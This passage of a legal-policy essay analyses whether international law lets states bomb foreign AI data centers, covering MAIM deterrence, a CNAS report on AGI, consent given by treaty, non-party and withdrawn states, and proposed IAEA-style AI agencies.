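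MAIM calls for clear signals because a rival that misreads a cyberattack as the start of a wider war may respond disastrously. However, the clearer A's escalation ladder is, the more plainly it is a threat. A could keep its warnings vague and stay in the uncertain part of the table, but this would sacrifice the predictability that is supposed to keep MAIM stable.

If A threatened B unlawfully, B could complain to the Security Council and take countermeasures that do not involve force. It could not bomb A in reply, because a threat alone is not an armed attack, though B might treat it as evidence that an attack was coming. An unlawful threat could also void a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the prospect of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, however, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening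 or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. If A got B to sign an inspection agreement by threatening to bomb the cluster, B could later argue that the agreement had never bound it. B would need good evidence of the threat, and could cite a published escalation ladder as part of that evidence.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear powers have lived with this rule for decades. They have published doctrines, put missiles on alert and told one another fairly openly what would provoke a launch. No court has ordered them to stop, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. If states can in practice threaten to destroy cities, it seems odd to prohibit them from threatening a data center.

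Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from standard nuclear deterrence in the condition attached to the threat. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if somebody attacks it or its allies. An armed attack would then give it a right of self-defense, and the legal question would be whether a nuclear response could be necessary and proportionate. Under MAIM, one state threatens to act because another is training a model, even though the other has attacked nobody. MAIM's threats are much smaller than nuclear ones, but that does not create a right of self-defense.

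A threat to strike data centers could be lawful on the same basis as nuclear deterrence if it were also conditional on being attacked first. "If you use your AI to attack us, we will destroy the data centers that run it" is an ordinary warning of self-defense, lawful provided that the response would be necessary and proportionate. But it would be of little use to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want the project stopped during development because they think a state facing a superintelligence may have no chance to respond.

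One passage in the 1996 opinion might help the case for MAIM more. The judges split seven to seven, and by the president's casting vote the court said it could not conclude definitively whether nuclear weapons would be unlawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's very survival was at stake. MAIM is also an argument about survival, but the passage concerns the choice of weapon by a state that is already defending itself. The judges did not suggest that fear for its survival could justify self-defence without an armed attack.

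States have seldom faced consequences for unlawful threats. Governments often say that all options are open, and other governments rarely bring a legal case over the words alone. A state that publishes an escalation ladder may reasonably expect to avoid enforcement too, but its own lawyers would still have to tell it that the threat was unlawful.

### *Superpowers and AGI*

On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a more specific discussion, *Superpowers and AGI*, by Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Stokes defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence. China, a permanent member of the Security Council, now takes the place of State B, and there is no AI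 treaty that it could have broken.

Press accounts and readers disagree about what Stokes proposes. The technology outlet TechRadar directly attributes to him the advice in its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Some readers looked for the quoted sentences about bombing on the CNAS website, could not find them, and concluded that the press had invented the story. The report's executive summary and introduction do not mention airstrikes. They recommend that the United States "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

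Stokes discusses bombing as one of several options for a state that has fallen behind. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that such a state could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar quotes his sentence on the "final option", which is to destroy things with missiles and bombs. Stokes calls this option the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. The order of these options closely resembles the MAIM ladder. Stokes also raises the possibility of preventive strikes before China has AGI.

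Stokes treats a strike as an option for the government to study but does not recommend carrying one out, so it is inaccurate to say either that he wants the bombing done or that he never discusses it. Some coverage also misstates his premise. Wilkins writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but CNAS describes an exercise set in a hypothetical world where AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether it will arrive.

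Neither the executive summary nor the introduction offers a legal ground for a strike, and the passages on bombing quoted in the press discuss retaliation and escalation instead. Stokes argues that stealing China's AGI would be justified "legally and normatively" because China has allegedly stolen American intellectual property. This argument is weak even for theft, since one state's past wrongs do not give another a general license to repeat them, and it does not support bombing.

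On 3 September, at an online event about the report, Stokes urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government to start working out what intelligence would justify such actions. This is sensible advice, since any claim of self-defense would need convincing evidence, but he did not specify which legal test the evidence would have to meet. Proof that China was six months from AGI, for example, would not by itself be proof of an armed attack.

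### The reaction in China

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure is "indistinguishable from terrorism". In an editorial, it warned that the global digital order will collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can be labelled a strategic threat. It called Stokes's idea a "preemptive strike", but a strike on an AGI that nobody has built yet would be preventive, which is harder to justify under international law.

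The newspaper also took Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. In context, he was comparing AGI with nuclear weapons and saying that policymakers should learn how the technology works. The worry behind the misreading is more serious, because CNAS has close ties to past administrations. The editorial expressed concern that CNAS's ideas could later become official policy through people who move between CNAS and government.

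Another Chinese outlet, Guancha (观察者网), covered the proposal under a headline calling it reckless in the extreme. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026) objects that a technology that does not yet exist has become a reason to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure, pushing technological competition toward open war. William Hartung, an American arms analyst of the Project on Government Oversight, made much the same criticism, calling it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of a future use that may never come about.

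These objections concern the danger of the idea and the choice of a civilian target, and they do not make the report an American threat under Article 2(4). Stokes left government years ago and does not speak for it. If the Pentagon ran his exercise in secret, it would look like ordinary contingency planning. If a president then told Beijing that the United States would bomb any data center found to be close to AGI, that would be a threat, and its legality would depend on the legality of the bombing.

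China could make the same announcement. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers for its own preservation, and the question is more serious legally than its tone suggests. Under the Charter, China has the same right as the United States, if any, to stop a rival's AGI. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a rule that permitted such strikes would expose more American data centers than Chinese ones. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposes MAIM, accepts this symmetry, which is what "mutual" refers to, but Washington would probably find it harder to accept as law.

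### When a state would be tempted to strike

A decision to strike would depend on beliefs that may turn out to be false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this about its rival may think it must choose between fighting now and submitting later. The rival's promise to use its lead gently will not reassure it much, because nothing would hold the rival to that promise once it was dominant.

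This is the usual logic of preventive war. The government must also believe that a strike would work and that it could bear the retaliation. It would have far less reason to take the risk if it expected to lose a few years but not its independence. Stokes, writing for CNAS, gives reason to doubt that the stakes are so high. He argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to put the system to work at an acceptable cost and might sometimes fail. He also warns that AGI may not arrive suddenly or observably. If so, A could bomb a project that was not close to AGI, or wait for a signal that never comes.

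Stokes divides the race into phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and finally both do. A state that follows MAIM would want to strike in the earlier phases, when its legal case is weakest. While state B is still training its model, a missile can destroy the chips and perhaps the only copy of the unfinished model, but B has attacked nobody and may never do so. Once B has the system and is preparing to use it against state A, A can much more plausibly claim that an attack is imminent. By then, however, B may have copied the model to other sites or may be using it to defend them.

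Some proposals try to make the choice less urgent. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, collectively argue that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. They suggest alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses, though it would bind only its members. Frelinger and Mueller instead propose making a country's AI industry more resilient, modeled on the Cold War measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. If A could survive coming second, it would have less reason to bomb B, and A could strengthen its own systems without threatening B or needing B's consent.

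## Consent given by treaty, and states that never gave it

If B agreed to the strike, A would need neither an armed attack nor a vote in the Security Council. A government that hides or protects a forbidden training run is unlikely to ask for missiles, however, so supporters of an AI treaty would want its agreement beforehand, when it joins. Their argument could run as follows:

1. A state may invite other states to use force on its territory.
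2. It may issue the invitation in advance and in writing.
3. An AI treaty could contain such an invitation from each party to the others.
4. A strike on a party that violated the treaty would therefore be lawful.

Few lawyers doubt that a state can invite another state to use force on its territory. They disagree about whether consent given years in advance is still valid, especially if the government objects at the time of the strike. An AI treaty cannot supply the consent of a state that never signed it.

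### What an invitation covers

Article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility sets out the general rule. If a state validly consents to another state's act, the act does not wrong the consenting state, provided that it "remains within the limits of that consent". The commission's commentary, in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, gives peaceful examples, such as passage through a state's airspace or an official investigation on its soil. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, add military ones. France intervened in Mali in 2013 at the interim president's invitation, and Russia cited a request from the Syrian government to justify its military action in Syria.

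The invitation must come from someone entitled to give it. Opinio Juris' *An Option for ECOWAS* (2024), an article on an international law blog, describes this as a governmental authority in effective control of the territory and population. B's government easily meets that test. Its consent would cover only B, so A would also need permission from any third country whose airspace its missiles crossed. A would also have to prove that B had consented, because the commission puts the burden of proof on a state that relies on an excuse of this kind.

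States have overstepped the limits of an invitation. In 1998, after a Turkish ultimatum, Syria agreed with Turkey at Adana on joint action against the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Raube (2023) points out in *Anticipatory consent to military intervention* that Turkey's 2019 offensive in northern Syria went far beyond the agreement's five-kilometer limit. Similarly, if B had agreed to the destruction of an illegal cluster and A also bombed the power plant that supplies the nearest city, B's consent would probably not cover the plant.

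### One operation or any future operation

When a government asks for help with a particular cluster, it knows the target, the date and roughly how much force to expect. Standing consent, written into a treaty, covers operations that nobody has planned yet. When another state relies on it, the target may be a building that did not exist when the treaty was signed, and the government that signed may have lost power. The International Law Commission's commentary distinguishes consent to a particular situation or course of conduct from consent that sets aside the underlying obligation. A treaty clause that lets any party bomb any other party's data centers for decades is uncomfortably close to the second kind.

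Three older examples do not inspire much confidence, because in each a stronger state claimed to be acting on the consent of a weaker one that was resisting it. Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to act to restore the constitutional settlement in Cyprus. Turkey relied on the treaty when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus had disputed the treaty's validity since at least 1964, and also maintained that Turkey had not met its conditions. The Soviet Union tried to justify its 1956 intervention in Hungary under the Warsaw Pact, and the United States cited its canal treaties with Panama when it invaded Panama in 1989.

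Most defense treaties avoid the problem. Raube lists several that require a fresh request before an ally may send forces, including the 1959 treaty between the United States and Liberia and the 1982 treaty between France and Djibouti. Treaties without that requirement usually refer to Article 51 of the UN Charter, as NATO's does, which keeps them within the ordinary law of self-defense. In 2011 the Institut de Droit International, a learned society of international lawyers, resolved that when military assistance is based on a treaty, "an ad hoc request is required for the ...". The resolution does not bind states, but courts and governments take the society's views seriously.

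Article XII of the draft AI treaty also refers to Article 51, which makes it a weak basis for consent. It never states that a party agrees to the use of force on its own territory. A's lawyers would have to infer that from the authorization of Protective Actions and the promise not to retaliate. The inference is possible, because a treaty can express consent in general language. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the International Court of Justice's 2005 decision in Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda, which treated an agreement to cooperate for "security and peace along the common border" as evidence that Congo accepted Ugandan troops.

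Article XII applies in the same words to parties and non-parties, though non-parties have consented to nothing. It reads like a claim that the acting state already has a right to strike, whether or not the target state consents. A better clause would have each party consent to the destruction of undeclared clusters on its own territory and specify who must confirm a violation before a strike. The African Union has a fairly similar clause.

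### Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act

African states adopted the founding treaty of the African Union (AU) in 2000, and all of them now belong to the union. Article 4(h) lets the AU intervene in a member state in grave circumstances, which it limits to genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene. A 2003 protocol would add serious threats to "legitimate order" to these grounds, but it had not entered into force when the legal scholar Svicevic examined it.

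The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has a similar arrangement. Under its 1999 protocol, one of its councils can authorize intervention by a two-thirds majority in several situations, including the overthrow of an elected government. When soldiers overthrew the president of Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS gave them a week to restore him or face possible military action, but it never carried out the threat. Most of the recent scholarship on standing consent comes from this crisis.

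Supporters of such clauses argue that the members have already agreed. Opinio Juris' *Why Art. 4(h) of the AU’s Constitutive Act Does Not Support UHI* (2018) puts it bluntly: the members "may not like that use of force, but they have consented to it". (UHI stands for unilateral humanitarian intervention, which means force to stop atrocities without the consent of the state concerned or the Security Council.)

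Buchan and Tsagourias give the fullest defense of consent given by treaty. They argue that this consent belongs to the state and survives a change of government. If every new government had to renew it, no treaty would be reliable. States may limit their own sovereignty, and in 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice called the right to make international engagements "an attribute of State sovereignty". Requiring fresh consent would also defeat the purpose of Article 4(h), because a government that is committing genocide is very unlikely to invite an army to stop it.

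This last argument applies well to AI. If B's government is backing the prohibited training run, a clause that permits a strike only with that government's approval at the time is nearly useless. The drafters of an AI treaty could fairly say that they wanted consent in advance because they did not expect to get it later.

Erika de Wet, a South African legal scholar whom Buchan and Tsagourias quote at length, holds instead that customary law requires fresh consent at the time of the operation, even where a treaty already permits it. She relies on how African states have applied their treaty clauses. In December 2015 the AU's Peace and Security Council told Burundi to accept a force to protect civilians or face intervention under Article 4(h). Burundi refused, and the following month the AU's leaders decided not to send the troops. In the Gambia in 2017, ECOWAS entered at the request of the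 newly elected president, Adama Barrow, after his predecessor refused to leave office.

Niyo (2025) argues in *More Stick and Less Carrot* that these cases support a requirement of fresh consent. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that it was doubtful whether Burundi's situation was grave enough for Article 4(h), and that few states objected to the AU's demand on legal grounds. The evidence is thin either way, because an organization may hold back for lack of troops or will rather than lack of a right to intervene. Still, A could not point to a clear modern case in which states accepted a treaty-based intervention over the protests of a functioning government.

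Article 4(h) also differs from the AI draft in its triggers, which are atrocities that international law already prohibits everywhere. Afronomicslaw's *Intervention in Response to Atrocities* suggests that the peremptory status of that prohibition could lend some support to a rule permitting force against atrocities, but considers it far from certain that the law has reached that point. The AI draft lacks this possible support because no peremptory norm prohibits a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

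The AU also decides collectively, whereas Article XII lets any one party decide alone. Part of Buchan and Tsagourias's case is that the ECOWAS treaty works like a constitution, so by joining, Niger accepted that ECOWAS's institutions would judge when the conditions for intervention existed. B would not have accepted the judgment of any such institution under Article XII, because A could judge the evidence and launch the missiles itself. Giorgio Gaja, who reported to the International Law Commission on the responsibility of international organizations, considered this point decisive in 2006. He wrote that a state may consent to a specific intervention, but that a general consent letting another state intervene "on its own initiative" conflicts with the peremptory ban on force.

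### If B objects while the aircraft are on their way

Suppose state B joined a treaty five years ago in which it consented to strikes on noncompliant AI data centers in its territory. When B's radar detects state A's bombers, its foreign minister calls A to say that B does not consent. Does that call revoke the consent B gave in the treaty?

The case between Congo and Uganda is the closest judicial authority. Ugandan troops were in eastern Congo with the Congolese government's permission until relations collapsed in the summer of 1998. The International Court of Justice held that Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August at the latest and needed no particular formality to do so. Raube notes that the Security Council treated the troops' continued presence after Congo withdrew consent as a violation of Congolese sovereignty.

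Buchan and Tsagourias instead reason that, since informal consent could end informally, consent given in a treaty can end only by the treaty's own procedure for withdrawal. This inference is reasonable, but the judges did not have to decide the point. They traced the permission to an informal understanding that predated the written agreement, so they never considered what happens when a government protests against an operation its treaty clearly allows.

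Raube takes a less absolute position than de Wet or Buchan and Tsagourias do. She takes advance consent seriously but would treat a protest by a state's recognized government as revoking it. This left intervention possible in Niger, because she did not regard the soldiers as the recognized government. Niyo asks whether a regime can revoke consent that exists to prevent its own seizure of power, and suggests restricting revocation in such cases, at least temporarily. But B's government is recognized and in control, so that objection would not apply to it.

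Assume that the treaty has a well-drafted consent clause and that A's strike stays within it. The competing views then give these results:

| What B's government does | Fresh request always needed | Protest revokes consent | Consent lasts until withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks A to strike | Valid consent | Valid consent | Valid consent |
| Says nothing | No consent | Valid consent | Valid consent |
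| Protests as the aircraft approach | No consent | No consent | Valid consent |
| Has given notice of withdrawal, which has not yet expired | No consent | Doubtful | Valid consent |
| Has left the treaty | No consent | No consent | No consent |

If B can revoke its consent by protesting, A has a reason to attack without warning, before B can object, even though the treaty was supposed to make force predictable. Drafters could avoid this by requiring a warning and stating that a protest does not end the consent, but de Wet and Gaja consider a clause invalid if it overrides the target's explicit refusal.

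If state A strikes over state B's protest, it can rely on consent only by adopting the view of Buchan and Tsagourias, and much of their case depends on a collective decision that Article XII does not provide for. Consent would be a weak defense under the present draft and an arguable one under a clause modelled on Article 4(h). The same holds if B is China or the United States. A permanent member that joined such a treaty could not use its veto to cancel its own consent, which may be one reason it would refuse to sign.

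### Peremptory norms and the primacy of the Charter

Peremptory norms and obligations under the UN Charter rank above an ordinary treaty. Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it conflicted with a peremptory norm when states concluded it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over conflicting obligations under any other agreement, without making that agreement void.

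Article 53 could void an entire AI treaty, because Article 44 of the Vienna Convention does not let states separate a clause that conflicts with a peremptory norm from the rest of the treaty. If Article XII were invalid on this ground, the provisions for training limits, inspections and the agency would be void too. No court has had to apply this rule to an intervention clause, and Buchan and Tsagourias know of no state or commentator who has called the ECOWAS treaty or the AU's Constitutive Act void. But a government that wanted to escape the training limits would have a reason to argue that Article XII voids the treaty.

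Suppose State C is a party to the AI treaty and hosts an air base that State A wants to use to strike a non-party. Article I of the draft treaty obliges each party to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. If the strike violates the UN Charter, C cannot cite that obligation as a reason to open the base, because under Article 103 Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

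Supporters of standing consent answer both rules by arguing that force a state has accepted is not force *against* it, so Article 2(4) does not apply. They argue that there is therefore no breach of the Charter for Article 103 to prevent and no conflict with a peremptory norm under Article 53. Niyo makes this argument about Article 103, saying that the prohibition on force presupposes the absence of consent.

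Article 20 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treats consent as a circumstance that excuses an otherwise wrongful act, but under Article 26 no such circumstance can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm. If consent were only an excuse, it could not justify a use of force that breached such a norm. Buchan and Tsagourias therefore argue that consent takes the operation outside the ban on force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter from the start, and most writers agree. The commission accepts that a state can agree to host foreign troops if their purpose is lawful.

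Buchan and Tsagourias also deny that the whole ban on force is peremptory, although the International Court of Justice quoted that description with apparent approval in 1986. They cite the International Law Commission's 2022 list of peremptory norms, which names the prohibition of aggression and does not mention lesser uses of force. This would not help A much, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, and a missile strike on a large building is a bombardment.

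The argument about force "against" a state establishes that neither Article 53 nor Article 103 bars force used with valid consent, but not that B's consent is valid. The Belgian lawyer Olivier Corten, another critic of standing consent, accepts that a state is not the victim of an operation it agrees to at the time, but denies that a treaty signed long before has the same effect. Buchan and Tsagourias respond that both kinds of consent concern the same conduct, and that the Security Council's own power to use force comes from a treaty, the UN Charter. That is a good reply to the view that no treaty can authorize force in advance, but it is less persuasive for Article XII, which gives the power to individual governments rather than a council.

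### States that never joined

If B never signed, there is no clause from which to derive its consent. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention states the basic rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. The next three articles deal with exceptions, and they are stricter about burdens than benefits:

- Under Article 35, a third state acquires an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state "expressly accepts that obligation in writing".
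- Under Article 36, a third state that receives a right must also assent, but the law presumes its assent until it indicates otherwise.
- Under Article 37, once a third state has accepted an obligation, ending or changing it generally requires the consent of that state and of the parties.

A's coalition could still use Article 35. B might refuse to join the treaty but accept its training limits in a letter, in return for access to chips. The limits would then bind B, and under Article 37 it could not normally drop them alone. But accepting the limits would not amount to consenting to force. B would have to give that consent separately and just as explicitly, and the doubts about standing consent would apply to it too.

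Non-parties that write no letter are the harder problem. Scher and colleagues believe that a halt must extend to every country, and that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other AI developers into the agreement or suppress their work "sufficiently". They expect other governments to sign once those governments understand the risks better and conclude that states must coordinate to avoid them. The coalition could also offer benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions where it needed stronger incentives. A state that joins to escape trade sanctions has generally given valid consent, since Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties procured by unlawful force but not those procured by economic pressure. If B is one of the few that hold out, A's lawyers could try three other ways of binding it.

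A treaty rule can bind states that never joined the treaty if it becomes customary law, as Article 38 of the Vienna Convention recognizes. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands tried to hold West Germany to a method of dividing the seabed from a convention it had signed but not ratified. States, including those whose interests the rule specially affects, must follow the rule extensively and almost uniformly because they believe the law requires it. The court found that this had not happened, and it declined to infer West Germany's acceptance from its public statements.

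A ban on large training runs would specially affect the countries that have the chips and the engineers. If B is one of them, its refusal is evidence that no custom exists. If B is a small country that has only recently bought 10,000 chips, A has a better case, but a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can usually exempt itself. Custom also takes time to form. In 1996, half a century after Hiroshima and despite many General Assembly resolutions, the International Court of Justice found no customary rule that prohibited nuclear weapons as such. Training limits that an agency's director-general can change overnight would have trouble becoming custom, since states cannot consistently follow a number that keeps changing.

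Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the organization's principles so far as peace and security require. It is a weak precedent for enforcing a treaty on states outside it, because it applies only to states outside the UN, and almost every government that could host B's cluster is a member. It also gives the task to the organization, not to individual states. The principles are those listed in Article 2, which include the ban on force but no limit on computation. An argument from Article 2(6) would therefore protect B at least as much as it threatened it.

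Some treaties seem to affect states that never joined them. In 1856 Russia agreed with Britain and France not to fortify the Åland Islands in the Baltic. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that the restriction still applied to whoever held the islands, and that Sweden could rely on it despite never having been a party to the treaty. Lawyers make similar claims about the 1959 Antarctic Treaty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN's founders, who represented the vast majority of states, had created an organization whose legal existence even non-members had to accept.

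If 150 countries founded an agency for superintelligence, B might have to acknowledge that the agency exists, but that alone would not give the agency any power over B. In the Åland case, the state that then owned the islands agreed to the restriction, which passed to later owners along with the territory. A's treaty would restrict land that had always belonged to B, without B's participation. When the International Law Commission prepared the Vienna Convention in the 1960s, it considered a special rule for treaties of this kind and left it out.

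### A duty without a right to bomb

Suppose a court agrees with A that every state has a duty to prevent large training runs on its territory, and B has plainly violated that duty. A still has no right to bomb the cluster, because the rule that creates a duty is separate from the rules on how states may enforce it.

The clearest comparison is genocide, whose prohibition is peremptory and binds even states that have not joined the Genocide Convention. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that states must do what they reasonably can to prevent genocide, but only within the limits of international law. If even genocide does not by itself entitle a state to bomb the perpetrator, bombing a data center to stop a training run would need a separate rule permitting it, which states have not made.

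Advocates of humanitarian intervention sometimes cite Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act as evidence that states accept force against governments that commit atrocities. A 2018 Opinio Juris article rejects this reading because the AU acts with the consent of the states that ratified its treaty, which makes Article 4(h) the "antithesis" of force without consent. The clause therefore cannot serve both as a model for consent among parties and as a precedent for force against states that never joined the treaty.

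### The nuclear holdouts

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has 191 parties, more than almost any other arms treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. The annotations to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website acknowledge this history. They argue that any non-signatory that created a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as "a mass thermonuclear exchange" and "must be treated accordingly".

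After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests in Resolution 1172 and urged both countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States imposed sanctions. Nobody claimed that the treaty entitled its parties to bomb the test sites. The Council would have had little reason to urge India and Pakistan to join if it had regarded the treaty as already binding on them. Ten years later, the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although it still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty.

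A's lawyers could object that governments may have left India alone because a strike would have started a war. Practice counts toward custom only when states act from a sense of legal obligation, so the absence of bombing does not by itself prove that bombing was illegal. But A claims a right to strike non-parties, so it must show that the right exists, and half a century of nuclear proliferation has produced no accepted example of such a strike based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The best-known raid of the period, Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, is an even weaker precedent because Israel was outside the treaty and Iraq was a party.

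The comparison of dangers in the annotations may well be an accurate prediction. If so, it belongs in an argument about self-defense, because a state that refused to sign the treaty has not consented to it, however great the danger.

### States that have left

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it "unless the treaty otherwise provides", but rights and liabilities that arose earlier survive. Article XV of the draft AI treaty provides otherwise by keeping a former party liable to Protective Actions. The former party agreed to that clause when it joined, so a state acting against it has a better argument than it would against a state that never signed.

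Some treaty clauses remain effective after a state leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy sector, continues to protect existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. Italy's withdrawal took effect in 2016, and investors could still bring claims against it. But Italy had agreed to compensate foreigners for investments they made while the treaty was in force. Under Article XV of the AI draft, B would have accepted airstrikes with no time limit, possibly over chips it bought long after it left.

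Standing consent is also weakest here, even according to its defenders. Buchan and Tsagourias answer the worry that Niger had signed away its sovereignty by pointing out that it could leave ECOWAS, because consent lasts only "for the life of the organisation or until the state withdraws". That answer fails if consent survives withdrawal. B would then have given other states a right to bomb it that no later government could cancel, which looks much more like a waiver of Article 2(4) itself than like consent to an operation.

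B must give 12 months' notice to withdraw, and Buchan and Tsagourias think its consent continues until the notice expires, though they doubt that an intervention in this period would be politically wise. B would probably try to shorten the wait. When North Korea announced its exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, it claimed that the exit took effect at once because it had suspended an earlier notice in 1993, one day before that notice ran out. The other parties have never settled whether it left validly. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso declared an immediate exit from ECOWAS in January 2024, but ECOWAS insisted on a year's notice.

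A could make a similar case if B left abruptly and kept its chips. Article XV requires a state to surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves, so A might argue that B had not completed its withdrawal and was still a party. This is A's most promising argument against a former member, but even if it succeeded, A would still be in the disputed position of striking a party that objects. If B served its full notice but kept the chips, it would remain responsible for breaking its promise to give them up. A could demand the chips and seek compensation, but the old promise would not be consent to an airstrike. If B completed its withdrawal, gave up its chips as required, and bought 10,000 new ones three years later, A's consent argument would rest almost entirely on the sentence in Article XV that B had renounced by leaving.

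## An AI inspection agency and Security Council authorization

Consent gives A little legal basis for the strike if B objects or never signed the treaty, but the Security Council could authorize it. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, every member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council could permit the destruction of the cluster whether B had joined an AI treaty, left it or ignored it. Proposals for international control of AI usually start with an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and most never explain how an inspector's report could lead to a lawful strike.

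### What the proposals ask for

The best-known version is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it on them. They did not want to stop superintelligence, and thought that doing so would require something like global surveillance and might fail anyway. They did not mention force or the Security Council, or explain what would happen to a government that kept the inspectors out.

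At a press conference in June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he favored an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create it (United Nations, transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He praised the IAEA for its expertise and for having some regulatory functions, "even if limited". In July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*, named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The IAEA sends inspectors, the aviation organization sets standards and the climate panel assesses research, but none of them can authorize force.

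The same year, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty that went further by capping the computation anyone may use to develop an AI system. Parties would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. The later draft on Yudkowsky and Soares's website has the same upper limit for training runs. Parties to the Miotti treaty would also declare where their large concentrations of chips are and negotiate to create an agency to verify and enforce the cap.

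Miotti's draft would also commit each party to reporting suspected dangerous AI projects to the Security Council. Parties would rehearse emergency plans for halting a training run as it reached the cap. That clause reads more naturally as a duty to be able to stop runs at home than as permission for an airstrike, and the draft has parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) has since urged governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot.

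Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also look to older treaties in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that the world has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now govern AI. The OPCW has inspectors but cannot authorize force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, its members bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

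The proposal with the most government support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September. In it, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states would be a mild response to a forbidden training run. Norway's prime minister, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and creates no agency. No leader of a permanent member of the Security Council signed it at launch.

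The 2025 draft treaties from Yudkowsky's circle are the exception, since they combine an inspectorate with an explicit clause on military action.

| Proposal | What the agency would do | If a state refuses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment | No answer given | None proposed |
| Guterres, 2023 | Gather expertise, regulate to a limited extent | No answer given | None proposed |
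| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | Verify and enforce the cap | Parties report suspected projects to the Security Council | None proposed |
| MIRI's drafts, 2025 | Inspect sites, monitor chips | Sanctions, appeal to the Security Council, Protective Actions | Any party may strike, on a claim of self-defense |
| Finland and Norway, 2026 | Set standards, enable verification | States meet | None proposed |

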